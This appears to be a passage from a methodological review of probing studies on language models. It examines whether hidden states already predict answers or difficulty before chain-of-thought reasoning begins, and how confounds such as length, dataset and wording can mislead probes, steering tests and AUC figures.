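The third criterion may also miss a model that uses the constraint perfectly. Suppose the probe scores two lure items at 2 and 1 and two controls at −1 and −2. A model that uses these scores well will prefer the correct answer on all four, perhaps by 5, 4, 4 and 5 respectively. The correlation between scores and preferences is then zero, because low scores help the model on controls just as high scores help it on lure items. If the researchers calculated the correlation over both kinds of prompt together, a low value is weak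 evidence of whether the model uses the constraint.

In the more informative patching test, Li and colleagues copied the final prompt state from the version that states the constraint into the version that leaves it implicit. In Qwen3-14B, this increased the odds of the correct answer over the tempting one by a factor of about 590 (e^6.38). The patched state may include the answer, since it contains everything the model computed at that position. But if the patch had only copied the answer, it should have pushed the model strongly towards the wrong choice on the controls, and the change there was small.

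In GPT-OSS-20B, the same patch had almost no effect. The model may not use the signal, but the researchers patched only one layer and one position, and they acknowledge that a wider patch might work. GPT-OSS also normally reasons before it answers, so the probability it gives to an answer straight after the prompt may be only weakly related to the answer it gives after reasoning.

Chain-of-thought prompting didn't solve the problem in ten other models. It raised average accuracy by only 1.2 points where the constraint applied and lowered it by 47.5 points on the controls. The models tended to bring up the constraint whether or not it applied. Such a large drop in models as strong as Claude Opus 4.6 may partly reflect the scoring, since a single model, Qwen3-32B, judged every answer. Li and colleagues did not probe the hidden states of these ten models, so we don't know whether those states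 still separated the two kinds of prompt.

### Answers that are readable before the chain begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's hidden state at the end of the prompt already predicts the answer it will give after reasoning. They ran five instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models on four sets of yes/no questions. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they took the hidden state at the colon. Their probe direction was the average state before a "yes" answer minus the average state before a "no".

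The AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on the plausibility of statements about sport. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, which requires working out the order of three objects. Reporting only the best layer may have inflated these figures slightly, as with Lugoloobi and Russell's scores.

They also replaced the written chain with three dots, or with a similar chain containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The last two columns are based on 50 questions per task that the model had answered correctly.

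| Task | AUC before the chain | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, chain of thought | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.000 | 75.2% | 87.0% | 6% | 78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.778 | 78.4% | 88.6% | 10% | 36% |
| Social behaviour | 0.998 | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0% | 14% |
| Sports | 0.961 | 79.6% | 87.0% | 10% | 42% |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on anachronisms by almost 12 points, although the final answer was almost perfectly predictable before the chain began. Some of that gain may therefore come from the prompt, which included worked examples of reasoning, rather than from the steps the model wrote. But a wrong chain still reversed the early answer in 78% of cases.

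The result with dots is weaker evidence that the model had settled on its answer early. After the dots, the model still has to process the words "So the best answer is:", and it can work out the answer from the question at that point. Most answers also stayed the same on logical deduction, even though the early state predicted them much less well there.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of random vectors of the same length at right angles to it. Steering along the probe's direction reversed more answers for every model and task. The random vectors also reversed many answers, with the rate generally levelling off near 50%, as expected from random guessing on yes/no questions. The gap was widest in the two largest models because random vectors affected them less.

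This shows that the direction matters while the model is writing, but not that the state at the end of the prompt determines the answer. Cox and colleagues added the vector only after the prompt, so they never changed the state that the probe had read. The vector was also present when the model wrote its final answer and, as they acknowledge, may have affected that choice directly. They could have separated this direct effect from any effect through the reasoning by stopping the steering before the answer.

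When steering produced a wrong answer, the chain of thought often contained one of two faults. In confabulation, the model generates a false premise and draws a conclusion that follows from it. For example, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a statement about him was plausible. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

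Confabulation suggests that steering can change the reasoning as well as the answer, while non-entailment suggests that it can change the answer alone. In a random sample of 200 steered chains, GPT-5-mini classified 108 as having both faults, 47 as confabulation only and 40 as non-entailment only. When the researchers repeated the classification, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same.

In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, steering had barely more effect than random vectors, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. Liu and Sreedhar similarly failed to steer R1-Distill on lure items. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on the text of the chain. But they had no matched instruction-tuned model for GPT-OSS, and a fixed vector may be a poor way to steer it.

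### The chain matters more on harder questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much the answer depends on the chain. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly in at least three steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer.

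The measure of difficulty is the model's ordinary accuracy on each dataset. The table gives the share of continuations that followed the error, with ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

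The three datasets differ in more than difficulty, and the kind of error also varied. The researchers changed numbers or operations on GSM8K and inserted misleading statements on the other two. To separate the effects, they also tried misleading statements on GSM8K, and Gemma followed only 6.5% of them. It followed 64.5% of numerical errors on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of error stay the same, the share of errors it followed ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts.

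In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. These are not shares of the total variation in outcomes. The regression represented difficulty as a ranking of four groups of tasks, so difficulty's share includes the effects of any other difference between the groups that follows the same order.

The exact rate on BIG-Bench Hard is also uncertain. Two people checked a random sample of continuations and found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of those from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The datasets ranked in the same order under both methods, with the human checkers finding 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

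R1-Distill followed far fewer errors, which Jia and Mu attribute to the model learning to check its work in training. But they changed steps in the text after its thinking block. If that block was still in the context, the model could copy the answer it had already worked out. Changing a step inside the thinking block would be a fairer comparison.

The results suggest that Gemma can get the answer to an easy question from the question itself, despite an error in the chain, but relies on the chain when the question is hard. This fits Goodfire's finding that answers become readable later in the chain on harder questions. Jia and Mu varied model difficulty by choosing different questions, not by changing how the model represents them.

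They found another signal that they could read but hardly control. A small neural network used the hidden states around the error to predict, with 86.2% accuracy, whether Gemma would follow it. Steering along a single probe direction had no reliable effect in 11,556 generations. Steering along eight directions at the strongest setting changed the outcome of 14 of 57 continuations that had followed the error.

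### A first guess that competes with the reasoning

If a model's first impression of a question is wrong, reasoning could remove that impression, or the impression could remain while the model gives a different answer. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They use "internal bias" to mean the model's guess at the answer, formed from the question before it reasons. To estimate this guess, they ended the thinking block immediately and collected 64 direct answers to each question.

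One task was to count how many times a letter occurs in a word that contains it at least three times. When the questions were in Chinese, R1's most common direct answer was right for 55.8% of the words, while its answer after reasoning was right for 99.2%.

The models wrote more when their direct answers were further from their final answer. Dang and colleagues split each dataset in half by this distance. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, the chains were 15% to 43% longer in the half with the larger distance. The chains mostly reached their first answer after a similar number of tokens whatever the distance, and the extra text came afterwards, as the model kept rechecking its result. This weakens the explanation that questions that are hard to guess are simply harder, but doesn't rule it out, since a question can be easy to get wrong without taking longer to solve.

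In the first of two counterfactual tests, the researchers deleted the question from R1-Distill's context as soon as its chain reached an answer. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the original chains averaged 10,796 tokens and first reached an answer after 5,023. With the question deleted, they averaged 7,706 tokens, so the text after the first answer shrank by 54%, from 5,773 tokens to 2,683. The reduction on the other four datasets was 31% to 36%. Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, though by only one correct answer on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025.

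Deleting the question also removes what the model needs to check its work, so shorter chains alone don't show that the early guess caused the rechecking. The difference in chain length between the two halves also narrowed, which is stronger evidence. On letter counting, chains in the half with the larger distance were 31.5% longer than those in the other half before the deletion and 15.2% longer after it. On AIME 2024, the difference fell from 43.1% to 12.5%.

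The second test changed the model's guess without changing the question. The researchers trained R1-Distill on false statements about how often the letter occurs in 500 words for which its guesses were close to its final answer. They also trained it on true statements about another 500 words for which its guesses were far off. The comparison models received the same kind of training on statements about other words.

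| Training | Average chain length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about the tested words | 455 tokens | 83.4% |
| False statements about other words | 356 tokens | 89.5% |
| True statements about the tested words | 412 tokens | 76.6% |
| True statements about other words | 601 tokens | 67.0% |

False statements made the chains 28% longer and true ones made them 31% shorter. Both differences are more than four times their standard error. Because the questions stayed the same, this is the best evidence that a model's prior belief about an answer affects how long it reasons. But the training changed the weights, so the new belief could have influenced any part of the chain, not only the guess before it.

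R1-Distill's direct answer can also still be predicted from its hidden states while it reasons. A small neural network predicted the model's most common direct answer with 85% accuracy from the average of the question's hidden states, and a second network reached 72% from states just before words such as "Wait". The direct answer was wrong for half of the test words, so a network that detected only the correct count would have scored about 50%.

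Dang and colleagues then tracked how the guess affected the model's answer during reasoning. They used 100 words for which the model usually guessed 2 but correctly answered 3 after reasoning, and they interrupted each chain of thought after every sentence to make the model answer. On average, the guess stopped affecting these answers once the model had spelled out the word. In the most strongly biased cases, its effect faded over several sentences.

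Reasoning seems to counteract the initial guess without erasing it. Later positions can still attend to the question's unchanged hidden states. In R1-Distill, attention to the question rose to more than four times its usual level just before the model rechecked its answer, though this doesn't prove that the question brought back the guess. All of these results are about the answer. A guess of 2 that conflicts with a count of 3 resembles the trap in a lure item, but the researchers didn't test whether the hidden states represent that conflict.

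### Changing only the difficulty signal

None of these five studies changes a model's representation of difficulty. The closest tests steered models on lure items and along the difficulty direction in mathematics and programming problems. They changed the hidden states throughout generation, so they can't show whether the state before reasoning affects the answer on its own.

A more direct test would give a lure item the probe score of its control before the model writes anything. If w holds the probe's weights, h is the lure item's prompt-end state, and the two items score s_lure and s_control, researchers could replace h with

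h′ = h + (s_control − s_lure) · w / ‖w‖².

The new state would have exactly the control's score and differ from the original only along w. The model would then write its chain freely. If it gave the trap answer more often than after a random change of the same size, the difficulty signal before reasoning would still be shaping the answer. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the model could recover the signal from its states on the question's other tokens. Researchers would have to change the score at those positions too. To find out whether reasoning training alters the effect, they would also have to repeat the test in both models of a matched pair.

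## Control experiments: what else a difficulty probe may be reading

Suppose a dataset has 100 hard questions and 100 easy ones, and 90 of the hard questions are long but only 10 of the easy ones are. A probe that detects only length, and labels every long question hard and every short one easy, gets 90 questions right in each group. The table shows how it performs on different selections from the 200 questions, with ties counting as half in the AUC.

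| Questions tested | Hard | Easy | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Long only | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0.50 |
| Short only | 10 | 90 | 90% | 0.50 |
| 10 of each class at each length | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0.50 |

Testing the probe within one length band lowers its AUC, which shows that it relies on question length rather than difficulty. Accuracy stays at 90% because nearly all the long questions are hard and nearly all the short ones are easy. When hard and easy questions are matched for length, both measures fall to chance.

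This signal would remain after any amount of reasoning training, because training doesn't change how long a question is. As long as length can be decoded from both models' hidden states, probes fitted before and after training would both score 90%. The researcher would report that the representation of difficulty hadn't changed, although using the same question wording is enough to produce this result.

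*Too long; didn't solve* (2026) reports that models generally fail more often on mathematics problems with longer statements or longer reference solutions. Part of this pattern may reflect real difficulty, since a longer problem can contain more conditions to track, so a probe's lower score after length matching doesn't prove that its original signal was spurious. If the probe still works after matching, it must detect more than length.

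Length can also be a hard baseline for probes to beat. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), no single probe on a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed a simple length rule at finding the faulty step in one type of failed solution. The comparison may be unfair to the probes, because in about half of the solutions the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step.

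### When the label and the dataset coincide

If a researcher takes each class of question from a different dataset, a probe can tell the classes apart by anything that differs between the datasets. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for types of reasoning in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 questions from LogiQA 2.0 to represent deduction, 250 from ARC-Challenge for induction, and 250 from αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). They ran all 750 through Qwen3-14B with thinking off and fitted a linear probe at each layer to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The probes' accuracy in identifying the type of reasoning was close to chance in the early layers and 100% at layer 32 of 40.

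They then predicted each hidden state from the question's dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction from the hidden state. A new probe on the remainder had an accuracy of about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

The method guarantees this result whatever the hidden states contain. Every deductive question comes from LogiQA and every LogiQA question is labeled deductive, so the label and the dataset are the same variable. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 5 and 7 for two deductive questions and 1 and 3 for two inductive ones. A regression on the dataset label predicts the averages, 6 and 2, and subtracting them leaves −1 and 1 in both classes. The separation disappears even if the coordinate represented a real difference between deduction and induction. The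 experiment shows only that this design can't separate reasoning type from dataset, and the states may still encode reasoning type.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may remove genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only the number of options and the response length. The number of options can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, because the probe remained nearly perfect on the two datasets with four options each. They report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, and interpret this as partial separation. But 33.3% is chance for three datasets. A working classifier should reach 66.7%, because only αNLI has two options and a guess between the other two datasets is right half the time.

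Their steering test is too small to settle the question. They added the difference between two types' average states while the model answered up to 15 questions it had got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random vectors of the same size. Five of the random vectors did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) ≈ 0.286. If they used all 15 questions, the steering vector corrected six answers and the random vectors corrected just under five on average.

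They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The reasoning best matched the description of the intended type 42.5% of the time, which they treat as close to the 33.3% chance rate. But over 750 texts, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so the model's reasoning may vary a little with the task.

Difficulty probes have the same problem whenever the hard and easy questions come from different sources. Even within the AMC dataset, a probe could rank problems partly by detecting which competition they come from. Checking the ranking within each competition would show how much of the correlation depends on detecting the competition.

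### An instruction that gave the answer away

A single added sentence can also mislead a probe, as happened in the first experiment in *CogBias*. The experiment gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B two versions of each question: a neutral version with a debiasing instruction, such as to think carefully and use only objective facts, and a biased version without one. Linear probes told the versions apart with more than 99% accuracy on average across layers. They were almost as accurate at the first layer recorded, and at the best layer they reached 100% for each of 30 judgement biases.

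The researchers concluded that the probes were detecting the instruction. A model should need several layers to compute something as abstract as susceptibility to a bias, and the signal is unlikely to be equally clear for 30 different biases. The first recorded states probably come from just after the first layer, where attention has already brought in information about the instruction. The paper describes them as plain token vectors, which is probably a mistake, because before any attention, two prompts that end in the same token are almost indistinguishable at that position.

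High accuracy in early layers is therefore a useful warning sign of a confound, but low accuracy there doesn't rule one out. Sahoo and colleagues' probe was near chance in the early layers, even though its label coincided perfectly with the dataset. All their prompts ended with the same words, so information from earlier positions, whether about format or reasoning, could only build up at the last position over several layers.

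The first *CogBias* probes also passed a shuffled-label test. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and refitted the probes, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the original scores weren't luck. But this test can't reveal a confound, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the confound. In the length example, the probe that detects only length would pass too.

In a second design, both versions contained guidance with the same structure and number of tokens. Both described the same mental shortcut, but one presented it as reliable and the other as unreliable. Accuracy averaged over layers still ranged from 93.8% to 99.8%, depending on the model and the family of biases. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the models represent the bias mechanism.

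That interpretation remains uncertain because the two texts still use different words. One says that earlier examples "often provide reliable indicators" and the other that they "do not reliably predict" what will happen, so a probe could succeed by detecting the negation. High accuracy in the early layers is still a warning sign. The average over 80 layers is 99.8%, which leaves a total shortfall of only about 14 percentage points, so every layer must score above 85%. The labels also record which guidance the model received, not whether its answer was biased.

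A probe fitted to one model scored about 50% on the other in both designs. The researchers treat this as a sign of a confound in the first design, but as evidence of model-specific representations in the second. The score supports neither conclusion, because there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinates.

Steering doesn't resolve the uncertainty. Subtracting the learned directions reduced biased responses by 26–32%, but subtracting random directions also reduced them, and the learned directions had an advantage of only 1.6%.

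### When difficulty is the confound

A probe that predicts whether an attempt will succeed may only be detecting how hard the problem is. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that a probe could predict success with an AUC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. The probe may have been detecting how the attempt was going, or only how easy the problem was.

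Suppose a model solves an easy problem in three of four attempts and a hard one in one of four. A predictor that gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score, and every attempt at the hard one the same low score, uses no information about individual attempts. Of the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one success and one failure, it orders nine correctly and one incorrectly. It ties on the six pairs from the same problem, and each tie counts as half, so its AUC is (9 + 3)/16 = 0.75.

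Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as

AUC = λ × AUC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUC between problems,

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, λ is 6/16, the AUC within problems is 0.5 and the AUC between problems is 0.9. With only one attempt per problem, as in David's data, λ is zero, so even a high AUC can't show that a probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

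To measure the two parts separately, Bulut used a public collection of 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. He ran the saved text through a compressed version of the model and fitted probes to its hidden states at several points in the chain. The within-problem figures come from the 22 problems with enough of both successful and failed attempts.

| Tokens into the chain | AUC over all problems | AUC within problems |
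|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

At four tokens, the probe nearly reproduced David's result when attempts at all problems were pooled, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). The model's success rate on the other 255 attempts at a problem predicted an attempt's outcome with an AUC of 0.981, without using that attempt's text or hidden states. In a larger set of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, where most problems had two attempts, the results of the other attempts alone predicted an attempt's outcome with an AUC of 0.873.

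The fall in the middle column suggests that states in the chain carry easily readable information about difficulty for only a few tokens, though the model can still use the question's own states through attention. But David's AUC stayed around 0.8 well past 100 tokens, while Bulut's was already below 0.6 at 16 tokens. The reconstruction matches David's first result but not how long the signal lasted, so the fading may depend on the model or the method.

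Bulut did find some information about individual attempts. Probes fitted to differences within problems reached an average AUC of 0.556 at 32 tokens. For three of the 22 problems, a separate probe told successes from failures after four tokens, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

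Another result suggests that hidden states can differ more clearly between attempts at the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that apply the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, hidden states added only about 0.05 to the AUC of a baseline that included token probabilities and question features such as length. But on 73 pairs of attempts at the same question, hidden states distinguished correct from incorrect attempts with an AUC of 0.740 (95% interval 0.636 to 0.831). Both attempts in a pair share the same question, so the question can't explain this result.

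The token limit can also change which problems count as hard. Bulut gave two small models, Ministral-3 and Gemma-4, between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens to solve problems from scratch. Excluding the problems each model solved almost immediately, Bulut found that the share Ministral reliably solved rose from 0% to 79% as the limit increased, while Gemma's share stayed between 10% and 12%. Many of Ministral's failures at the lowest limit therefore happened because it ran out of tokens. A low limit will cut off reasoning-tuned models more often because they write more, so the same problems may appear harder for them than they are.

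The token limit can also create apparent breakthroughs during a chain. If researchers cut a chain at successive points and let the model continue for 1,024 tokens each time, the model may start to succeed only because the remaining work now fits within the limit. Bulut compared these continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Only 1 of 178 problem-model pairs had a partial chain that met his criterion for a value that fresh attempts couldn't match.

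### Random labels and data splits

Sahoo and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's warning that high probe accuracy may reflect the probe's complexity rather than how well the model represents a property. A control task tests for this by training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels.

Suppose a researcher records 10 hidden states for each of 100 questions and assigns each question a random binary label, shared by all its states. If the researcher splits the 1,000 states at random, nearly every question will have states in both the training and the test set. A probe that can recognise individual questions could then approach 100% accuracy on the random labels. If each question's states are all in the same set, accuracy should fall to about 50%. Much higher accuracy on the real labels than on the random ones is evidence that the probe has found more than the identity of the questions.

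Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided this problem when they fitted probes to states from chains of thought. They divided the questions, rather than the individual states, into five groups, so they never tested a probe on states from a chain used to train it.

Splitting a lure item and its control between the training and test sets can lower a probe's accuracy. If the bat-and-ball problem is in the training set and its control is in the test set, a probe that detects the story will wrongly label the control as a lure. Splitting up rewordings of the same lure item inflates accuracy instead, because they share both the story and the label. Researchers should therefore keep each problem, its control and all their rewordings in the same set.

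### Testing on new templates and datasets

Keeping both members of a pair in the same split isn't enough if every pair uses the same wording. *CogBias* splits its data by pair, but it appears to use the same guidance texts for every pair in a family of biases, so the same telltale phrases occur in both the training and test data. Testing the probe on differently worded guidance texts would show whether it had learned more than those phrases.

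A stronger test also changes the task. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested the probe from each of their 25 tasks on the other 24. In both models, the probes scored above chance in 587 of the 600 combinations. The average AUC in Llama fell from 0.84 on a probe's own task to 0.71 on other tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. The probes had therefore learned something the tasks share, along with a good deal that is specific to each task.

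For lure items, researchers could train a probe on problems like the bat and ball and test it on base-rate problems, which also have a tempting wrong answer but share few words or calculations with the training problems. If the probe still worked, that would be strong evidence that the model has a general signal for tempting answers. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model may represent each kind of tempting answer clearly but along a different direction.

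### A minimum design for separating difficulty from wording

The test questions have to separate the lure from the phrases that usually come with it. The bat-and-ball problem and its usual control differ in the words "more than", so a probe could succeed by detecting that phrase. Frederick's problem about the banana and the bagel is one way to check for this.

| Problem | Tempting wrong answer | Can include "more than" |
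|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball cost $1.10; the bat costs a dollar more | Yes | Yes |
| Bat and ball cost $1.10; the bat costs a dollar | No | No |
| Banana and bagel cost 37 cents; one costs 13 cents more | No | Yes |

A probe that detects the phrase will group the banana problem with the lure item, while one that detects the lure will group it with the control. Items with a lure but not the phrase, such as base-rate problems, would supply the remaining combination. Researchers would also match the groups for length, use many templates, and hold some out for testing.

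They would then compare the hidden-state probes with baselines that use only the text. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes useful checks for probes that predict the difficulty of planning problems from Qwen 3.5's hidden states. One baseline uses only which of eight tasks a problem belongs to, and another uses only simple features such as the number of possible actions. The researchers also remove those features from the hidden states before refitting the probe, and repeat the test with shuffled difficulty scores. Running the probe on a model with random weights, like the one Zhang and colleagues tested, would also show how well it can predict difficulty without anything the model learned in training.

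Both models in a matched pair receive the same questions, so a text baseline gives the same result for both. It can explain why their probes score the same, but not why they would differ. If two hidden-state probes both have an AUC of 0.85 and a text baseline also reaches 0.85, the equal scores are weak evidence of how either model represents difficulty. If careful matching of the questions lowers the text baseline to 0.5, the same two scores are much stronger evidence of a shared signal.

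Both models also need the same difficulty labels and, as far as possible, the same prompt format. Applying each model's probe to the other would then test whether the direction has changed. Researchers who want to claim that nothing changed should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. With 235 lure items and 235 controls, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a small change could easily go unnoticed.

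The main comparisons of instruction-tuned and reasoning-tuned models follow only part of this design. Liu and Sreedhar used contrastive items and matched architectures, and checked how Qwen's template affected the probe. However, they mention no control for length or wording in their abstract.

Lugoloobi and Russell used the same human difficulty scores for every model, so differences in labels can't explain why their instruction-tuned and distilled models matched on AMC problems. The wording of the problems was also the same for every model, and that could explain much of the match. In the later GPT-OSS study, the wording of AMC problems alone predicted human difficulty well, though not as well as hidden states did.

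*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* has stronger controls. It shares labels within each pair, corrects for chain length, and includes a baseline of surface features. The baseline did so poorly on Codeforces that these features probably don't explain the similar scores at the end of the prompt. But it didn't include which words appeared in each problem, and the study didn't use lure items.

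Before Lee and colleagues added their controls, probes scored almost the same on the instruction-tuned Qwen model and the distilled one. With the controls, the signal was much weaker in the instruction-tuned model. Some of that gap may arise because the control for uncertainty about the first word is calculated separately for each model, so it can remove more of the signal from one than from the other. Still, two probes with similar raw scores can detect very different things.
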